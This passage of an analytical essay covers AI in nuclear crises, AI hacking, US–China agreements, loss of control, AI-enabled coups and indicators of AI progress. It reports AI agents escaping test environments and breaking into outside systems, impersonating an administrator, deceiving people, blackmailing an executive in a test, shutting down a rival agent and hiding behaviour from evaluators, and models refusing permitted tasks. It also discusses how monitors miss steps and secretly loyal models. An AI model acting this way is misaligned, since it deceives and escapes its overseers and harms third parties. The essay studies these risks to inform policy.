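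An AI adviser's behaviour also matters less if people are good at ignoring bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with help from AI or from a person. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew most did better. A short training course could therefore make officers worse at judging when to trust AI. The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, but professionals can also trust automated systems too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. Their software had misidentified friendly planes, and their crews had only moments to question it.

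A rival, or a third country that wanted a war, might also feed an AI adviser false data to mislead it. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that frontier models are vulnerable to manipulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats military decision support as a high-risk use of AI. It recommends independent review, logs that investigators can check afterwards, and tests of how people work with the system. These measures would help, but they would not give commanders more time to decide.

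### Could AI make a crisis safer?

There is a serious case that AI could make crises between nuclear powers less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might misread rivals less often than tired and frightened people do, and might help to monitor arms control agreements. In the invented crisis, a better system would have shown the president that the launchers' movements could also be defensive, and how little data it had to tell the two explanations apart. Faster analysis could also leave more time for thought, provided that armies use the time they save to check rather than to shoot sooner.

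AI is harder to use for verification. It could search satellite images every day and confirm that a rival's missiles were still in their bases, which would be reassuring. But a system that can always find mobile launchers also gives its owner the information needed to destroy them. The more reliably AI can find these weapons, the more reason the rival has to hide them or to fire early in a crisis. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by counting weapons at agreed places and times instead of tracking them continuously. Both governments would also have to trust the software, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

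Militaries mostly want AI for its speed, but AI advice is probably more useful in the early days of a crisis, when officials have time to question it, than in the last 20 minutes.

### How good AI became at hacking in 2026

Doubts about command systems depend partly on how well AI can break into networks, which improved very quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the institute's hardest network, which simulates a company with hardened systems and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these newer OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra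 was $168.

The test favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nuclear command networks are also far more isolated than a company's. The test therefore can't show that AI could break into one. But it is now harder than it was a year earlier for a security official to assure a president that nobody has got in.

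The ability will also spread. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by spring 2027 anyone could download a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use in September. A criminal gang could then carry out the kind of intrusion that set off the fictional crisis, and investigators might need weeks to work out that no government was behind it.

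### Attack against defence

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities across the software industry by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so they have not become better at using a typical flaw. But that share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 in 2025.

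These figures also leave out the flaws that matter most between states, because an intelligence service that finds a way into a rival's network doesn't publish it.

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But defenders struggle to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), reported VulnCheck's count of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. Maintainers had fixed 217, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them, so only about 4 per cent had a fix.

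In the long run AI may well favour defenders, because they can keep removing flaws until few are left. Until 2029, attackers probably have the advantage wherever repairs are slow, including in much military equipment, which armed forces must retest after every change. Against nuclear forces, cheap hacking still seems more likely to cause false alarms and dangerous precautions than to disarm a country, and a failed attack could bring retaliation.

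### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography hides military messages from outsiders and proves that an order is genuine. In early December, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

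In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The list of affected systems is not public, and nothing released so far suggests that it includes any country's nuclear forces.

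Other governments may still worry, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Chinese officials know that it has learned of weaknesses they haven't seen. Publishing the details would let every country repair its systems, but it would also help criminals. Keeping them secret protects the public but gives Beijing a new reason to doubt its own networks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because such discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, keeping the details secret for a long time would mostly delay the repairs.

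### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the new US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue covers AI in general. The two governments announced it after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. American and Chinese commitments on AI and crises differ a lot in how firmly anyone has written them down:

| Commitment | In writing? | What is undefined |
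|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes, in both governments' accounts | How either side could check |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, in both governments' accounts | What it should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes, in both governments' accounts | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Only as a promise, in China's account | Whether it would create a new hotline |
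| Human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | No | "Major" and "involvement" |
| Dialogue on nuclear risks, with Russia (November 2026) | Yes, in a joint declaration | When, where and at what level |

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) use almost identical wording on the dialogue and the incident channel. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. By mid-November the public statements still did not cover staffing or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

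In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo expected that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

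The channel might have helped in the invented crisis, but only if the Americans could offer more than a denial. If Chinese officials thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the strange code was American, a denial would not change their estimate, because Washington would deny it either way. Evidence, such as the same code in an American company's network, could remove their suspicion. But if an innocent United States could produce convincing evidence 60 per cent of the time, failing to produce any would raise the Chinese estimate to 52 per cent.

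The military memorandum would deal more directly with a crisis like this. UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* notes that the promise to conclude the memorandum was missing from the White House's list of results. Kommersant's *SCMP*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, says the talks were moving slowly in mid-November because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about the memorandum's scope. Experts it cites consider existing military channels suitable for accidental collisions at sea or in the air, but too limited for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

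A hotline is also useless if one side won't answer, and China has cut contact during the kind of dispute in which it would be needed most. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and that the two sides have used it little since agreeing to restore it in 2023.

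The November understanding rests on one American official's account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describe the promise as covering "any military decisions" in one place and only "major military actions" in another. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

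The 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden was narrower and firmer. Both governments' official accounts included the principle of human control over nuclear use, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It is also clear what counts as using a nuclear weapon, whereas a "major" action may or may not include a naval blockade or a large cyberattack.

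Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the newer understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. From outside, a missile battery that needs an officer's approval to fire looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Human involvement can also mean very little, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003. In the invented crisis, both presidents could have gone to war without breaking the promise, because it limits what AI may decide but not what it may advise or how little time it leaves people to decide.

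The prospects for anything stronger before 2029 are modest. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In their Shenzhen declaration, he, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February with nothing to replace it, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted. Smaller steps need no treaty or inspectors. The American and Chinese governments could name the officials who answer the incident channel, rehearse using it, and agree to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan.

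## Losing control of AI, or leaving control to a few people

Hotlines and agreements between governments are useful only if each government can control its own AI. People would lose that control if AI systems pursued unintended goals and nobody could stop or correct them. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, calls this an AI takeover in lectures reprinted in Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). After a takeover, even a president would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as an ordinary person would be to stop the American military.

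If an AI agent deletes a company's records by mistake, that is an accident, and the company can switch the agent off and repair the damage. If a criminal uses the agent to rob a bank, that is misuse. If the agent copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach and kept itself running there, that would be a loss of control. An accident can also turn into a loss of control if people notice it too late.

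Specialists sometimes mean different things by "losing control" of AI. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. People could lose the ability to change course years before anyone dies, or before anyone notices.

### Four premises and the objections to them

The argument that companies could lose control of their AI has four premises:

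1. Training does not reliably give models the goals their developers intend.
2. More capable models are harder to check.
3. When AI does the research, people have less time for checking.
4. Competition discourages companies and governments from stopping.

Developers can't write a goal directly into a model, so they reward behaviour they like. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to do honest work and one that aims for high scores will act alike until cheating would earn a higher score. A model can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't shut down, so it could become dangerous without any hostility towards people. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

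One objection is that AI failures may be too erratic to lead to a takeover. Anthropic researchers found that models' errors became less consistent as tasks got harder, and predicted that AI would more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a wrong goal. Kinne (2026) replies in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that their method requires tasks with known right answers, so it reveals little about open-ended work. Customers also pay for agents that pursue long tasks consistently, and companies are trying hard to build them, so erratic behaviour may not protect people for long.

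In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that companies teach models to cheat and flatter by training them on narrow measures such as test scores and user approval. He sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He largely accepts the premise about today's methods, and disagrees with Christiano mainly about how hard it would be to find better ones.

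Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. In a test set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Several later Claude models never did so in the same test, but Anthropic cautioned that they might have known about it beforehand. Even without such knowledge, a model that misbehaves in none of 100 runs could still do so about 3 per cent of the time. Anthropic has acknowledged that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

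Companies also monitor models while they work. But frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

An imperfect monitor can still help, though. If a takeover needed 100 suspicious steps and a monitor had an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting each one, it would detect at least one more than 99 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to build several imperfect safeguards. But the chances may not be independent, because a capable model that found one blind spot could use it for every step. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. Christiano expects parts of AI development to become so hard to follow that people will need AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).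 Nobody has yet shown that this works when the reviewer is much weaker than the model it reviews.

Safety checks take time, and they may fall behind as AI research speeds up. If a company needs two months to study a new model, AI capabilities advance in the meantime, and they advance further when research is faster. The checks would keep up if faster AI research sped up safety work equally. That seems optimistic, because models improve fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, and new ways of finding a model's hidden goals are hard to grade. Some checks also require people to read, argue and change their minds, which takes time.

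**Competition.** The critic Nathan Calvin pointed out that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson worries mostly about ordinary harms, so his criticism doesn't depend on believing that AI could take over.

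Amodei argues that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". He says Anthropic had models as capable as Mythos in February 2026 but waited until June to make them generally available, losing much of its lead. That delay and the pauses at both companies later that year show that competition doesn't rule out delays of weeks or months. But Amodei thinks the strategy works much better if Anthropic stays at the frontier, which limits how long the company can wait.

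Christiano worries that model theft would make it harder for AI companies to stop. If a company paused because its newest model was dangerous, and someone stole that model, the company would be in a close race against a less careful rival.

### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 bear on the first two premises. In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The newsletter Telling the Future reported that hundreds of agents took part and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. The Korea Times quotes a message in which OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking outside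 systems was beyond their assignment, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange notes on their tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that the agents impersonated the site's administrator and that OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. During a British government test, agents invented human identities to deceive people. A Claude agent tried to put malicious code into a public software package, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

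Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth at first and found it in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

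Three incidents in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar tests would produce about 21 incidents, so a company that runs agents on this scale can see rare failures regularly.

In October, Anthropic reported more unauthorised actions on real websites. Exame describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to demonstrate how to use web pages, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. The police system classified the tip as spam. Anthropic said the incidents had limited impact. It restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

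The four cases with the configuration mistake are weak evidence of misaligned goals, because Claude had been told that nothing it attacked was real. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic similarly blamed the configuration rather than misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that argument. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, since agents continued after recognising that they were breaking the rules. However, they were still trying to get a test score, which is very different from trying to gain control over people.

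Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound human, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. But a program can break into a computer in pursuit of a high score without having feelings or free will. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

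It is unclear whether more capable agents would take those further steps. thezvi lists milder possibilities in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). For example, an agent might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else, or people might notice in time. The incidents therefore support the first premise much better than they support a prediction of takeover.

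### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In a staged test where several agents competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 had shut down a rival agent. It had also hidden unwanted behaviour from its evaluators.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would very likely be noticed. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report's low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the models being well-behaved or too weak to do much damage.

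METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

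The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked it or removed passages, but did neither.

A model that is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes less safe with every improvement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July 2026 models posed a low risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the company didn't recognise that its models had crossed the threshold. The low-risk finding for the July models is little evidence about the safety of those that Anthropic will train in 2027.

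### How likely experts think a takeover is

Christiano sees a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within 6 to 12 months. When pressed for a figure, he said the risk of losing control within the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the chance of an eventual takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Multiplying these two figures gives about 17 per cent, which roughly fits his view that the risk over the next year would be significantly higher than 10 per cent at full speed.

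He reasons from mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade. Machine learning research is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are putting far more effort into automating it. If it sped up in the same way, models trained to get high scores could become much more capable before anyone fixed how they are trained.

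Christiano held similar views before the recent evidence. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which most people die, and up to a 50 per cent chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). His estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed most since then. He says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

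Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the safety of its AI systems, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported in September 2026 that Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. The extinction estimate is mostly about models that don't exist yet. Hubinger thinks researchers are not clearly on track to learn how to align those models before companies build them.

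Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed a 10 per cent estimate from Hinton as "not grounded on science", Freedom Bunker reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future also rejects Hubinger's figure, and worries more that large numbers of AI agents could harm banks and the internet in the next few years.

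| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | People lose control of AI | Next year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next decade | Above 10% |
| Hinton | AI escapes control and wipes out humanity | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Telling the Future | AI kills everyone | Next decade | Below 10% |

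Averaging these figures would be misleading because they refer to different events and periods, and some assume that no one slows down. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to calculate from, so any number expresses a personal opinion. Huang is right that there is no scientific estimate, but that doesn't make the risk small.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement soon either. Suppose someone considers a yearly risk of 10 per cent and one of 1 per cent equally likely. After a year without a takeover, that person should still give the higher figure a 48 per cent chance of being right. Researchers would learn much more from evidence about the four premises, such as a reliable way to detect hidden goals or a model that resisted being shut down outside a test.

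Breakthrough Journal similarly recommends examining the actual routes to catastrophe instead of arguing about a single number. It admits to having no special expertise in AI, but has spent years studying predictions of environmental disaster. It expects the new risks to resemble familiar ones more than either side admits, and to have remedies that are readily available. The comparison works well for hacking and poor security, but less well for a model that deceives its own developers, which has no close precedent.

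The estimates can still help with decisions that don't depend on the exact figure. Better security and outside evaluators would be worth their cost whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The case for a long worldwide halt is less clear, because it would delay new medicines and might break down and lead to a worse race, so its supporters need more than an estimate to justify it.

### If AI obeys only a few people

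Learning how to control AI would not settle who controls it. Acemoglu asks whose objectives an "aligned" AI would serve, since the people who run AI companies and most workers want different things. Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. Suppose a coup needs 20 military units and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only about 12 per cent. If AI replaced 18 of them and always obeyed, the chance would rise to 81 per cent.

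*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leadership. A few developers could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and armies could then install those successors without knowing about it. Finally, a small group could have AI abilities that nobody else could match, such as hacking or military planning.

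Something like that last situation existed in 2026, when for several months everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's restraint. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, the company's model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the company could have exploited them. Instead, it gave selected partners access so they could repair the software. thezvi also hoped that the government would not try to take over the model for its own attacks.

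Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Companies would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including heads of state and the companies' own executives. Outside auditors would check the models for secret loyalties. Several independent institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so that none could outmatch the rest. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier.

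The first of these safeguards could make models harder to control. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's models have sometimes refused permitted tasks that they judged to be unethical, and that Anthropic considers this behaviour hard to predict. But a model has to use judgement to recognise an illegal order from a president. Developers could limit the problem by training models to refuse openly and do nothing more, because secret resistance would take the decision away from people altogether. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals, so companies would also need rules to stop any one executive from doing so alone.

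### The cost of putting AI in one place

People who fear that a rival will steal or overtake American AI often want to concentrate it in one well-guarded project. They have good reasons. In a summary of Christiano's interview, thezvi doubts that anyone could protect a model running in data centres around the world from a determined government. A model that stays inside one company is easier to protect. A single project would also have no domestic competitor, so it could stop more easily if a model seemed dangerous.

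But it would also make seizing power easier. Fewer people would know what the AI could do, secrecy rules would discourage them from speaking up, and no other company would have an equally capable system to help detect or resist abuse. Even the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which humanity keeps control of AI, leaves a few dozen people with most of the power.

Keeping several companies in the race provides some protection against a few people controlling AI, but it also adds pressure to cut corners and gives thieves more places to attack. How to weigh these effects depends partly on which danger seems closer. Christiano's timeline is a reason to prefer whatever makes it easiest to stop within the next year. If Acemoglu is right that better training can keep models under control, who commands them matters more.

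The choice is less stark if governments separate storing a model from deciding how to use it. A few secure sites could store the weights, while several institutions would have to approve the most sensitive uses. Congress, the courts and independent evaluators could inspect records of what the model did without being able to copy the model. More inspectors would mean more people for foreign spies to recruit, but stealing records is much less useful than stealing the model. Governments would have to set this up while leaders still depend on people who can refuse orders, because a leader whose AI could replace those people would have little reason to agree.

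## Signs that would show which scenario is under way

Safeguards against a coup, a war or a loss of control take months or years to set up, so governments need to know early how fast AI is developing and whether anyone is holding it back.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful if its value would differ between scenarios, can be measured early enough to act on, and is hard to fake. The price of using a given model would be a poor indicator because it would probably fall in every scenario.

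Bayes' rule shows how much a new reading should change someone's estimate of each scenario's probability. In this invented example, an observer considers fast and slow progress equally likely, and deliberate pacing half as likely as either. Then one company's score on the capabilities index rises by 15 points in six months, twice the recent pace for the whole field. For each scenario, the observer multiplies the starting probability by the chance of such a rise in that scenario, then divides the product by the sum of all three products, which is 31 per cent.

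| Scenario | Chance before | Chance of such a rise in this scenario | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Slow | 40% | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Deliberately paced | 20% | 15% | 3% | 10% |

If the company could have got the same rise by training its model for the tests, the chance of seeing that rise might be 40 per cent in both the slow and the paced scenarios, so the observer should give fast progress only a 50 per cent chance. A second index built from similar tests would add little, because the same training would raise both scores.

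Even honest reports can be out of date. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the public's information could be seven months old. If the pace of progress has doubled, those seven months contain as much progress as 14 months did before. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

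### Readings from inside the companies

The most direct indicator is how much AI research people still do. Anthropic sorts its research work into levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the share of this work at AL4 had risen from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and that no area had reached AL5.

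The predictions in this table are rough judgements. "Slow" covers both a plateau and steady progress.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Fast | Slow | Deliberately paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the capabilities index | About 15 points a year for the field | 25 points or more in 2027, faster in 2028 | 15 points or fewer in both years | 15 points or fewer, with jumps after waiting periods |
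| Real-world task length at 80% success | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google | Hours in 2027, days in 2028 | About 30 minutes in 2027, 45 in 2028 | Similar to slow, or longer if companies work on reliability |
| Research that AI leads at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Most of it in 2027, nearly all without people in 2028 | Levels off at around half | Keeps rising, but people approve each new model |
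| Largest training run | Not public | Several times larger each year | Growth slows by 2028 | Runs start late or stay below an agreed size |
| Gap between internal and released models | Perhaps three or four months at Anthropic | Six months in 2027, best models kept internal in 2028 | Three months or less | Six months or more, with outside evaluators studying the models |
| AI company revenue | Anthropic's grew by nearly half in the third quarter | Grows at least fourfold a year, unless companies keep their chips for research | At most doubles in 2027, flat in 2028 | Growth dips when releases slip |
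| Safety's share of research computing | About 6% at Anthropic in one week of July | Stays below 10% | Changes little | 20% or more by 2028 |
| Announced delays | Anthropic's next model put back to January 2027 at the earliest | Days or weeks | None | Months in 2027, shared rules in 2028 |

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that if the share of research led by AI keeps growing as it did in 2026, Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the share instead stayed at around half through 2027, that would be good evidence for the slow scenario. But Anthropic chooses the tasks and defines the levels, and a person overseeing AL4 work might be correcting it constantly or barely looking at it.

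OpenAI reports how long its agents work. By August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *2027* by therandomarchivist. This figure is much less informative than a measure of successful work would be, because an agent that runs all night and fails counts the same as one that succeeds.

Slow progress and deliberate pacing could look almost identical on the capabilities index and in real work. Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI would grow to about half an hour by the end of 2027 if it kept doubling every year and a half, whatever the cause of the slow pace. The best way to tell the two apart is to check whether companies are leaving chips idle or moving them to other work when they could be training. That would suggest deliberate pacing, because a company slowed by technical problems would want to try its next big run as soon as it could.

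Companies' actions on pacing are stronger evidence than their statements. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interpreted the company's share-offering documents to mean that, apart from admitting evaluators, it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for other companies. Anthropic gave something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of its willingness to pace than any essay, but it is also short enough to fit the fast scenario.

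The share of computing power that goes to safety could also be a sign of pacing. Anthropic warns that the measure is imperfect because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A company could also easily inflate it by relabeling ordinary reliability work as safety research.

**Training compute** used to be the standard measure of progress, but companies now publish little about it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a year earlier, though they stressed that they were very unsure. If they were right, AI improved rapidly for a year without substantially larger runs, so flat training compute would be only weak evidence of a slowdown. A sudden tenfold jump would strongly suggest that no pause was under way.

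The gap between internal and released models obscures the other signs. Anthropic measured its acceleration at 1.7 times for the release of Haiku 5.5, Infobae reported. METR got 1.9 times because it included newer models that the public could not use. A growing gap could mean that a company was saving its best models for its own research, or that it was testing them carefully. Outsiders could tell the difference only if independent evaluators were inside the company and free to describe what they saw.

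Revenue is hard to fake because auditors check it, but it is a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, according to Fortune, around the time METR was finding faster progress inside the company. thezvi blames the slowdown partly on strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of some Claude models. Even at the slower rate, revenue would grow more than fourfold in a year. A modest slowdown would be weak evidence against the fast scenario, but a collapse would be strong evidence, because revenue pays for chips.

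### Signs from governments and rivals

The geopolitical indicators say less about how fast AI is progressing and more about whether it is making conflict likelier.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Which way a change would point | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of Chinese models | About three months on benchmarks | Nine months or more: fast American progress that rivals cannot copy | Also grows when a Chinese company delays a release |
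| Chip supply | Huawei expected to make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | A rising Chinese share: a closer and longer race | Leaves out smuggled and rented chips |
| State control of laboratories | Voluntary accord in the US, no sign of nationalisation in China by August | Security clearances or a single national project: racing | A government could use the same powers to slow down |
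| Protection of data centres | Iran bombed Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026 | Air defences or hidden sites: fear of attack by a rival | Ordinary wars also threaten data centres |
| Reported thefts | Many reports of distillation, no good count of stolen models | Theft of a frontier model: a closer race and less room to pause | Nobody may notice a careful theft |
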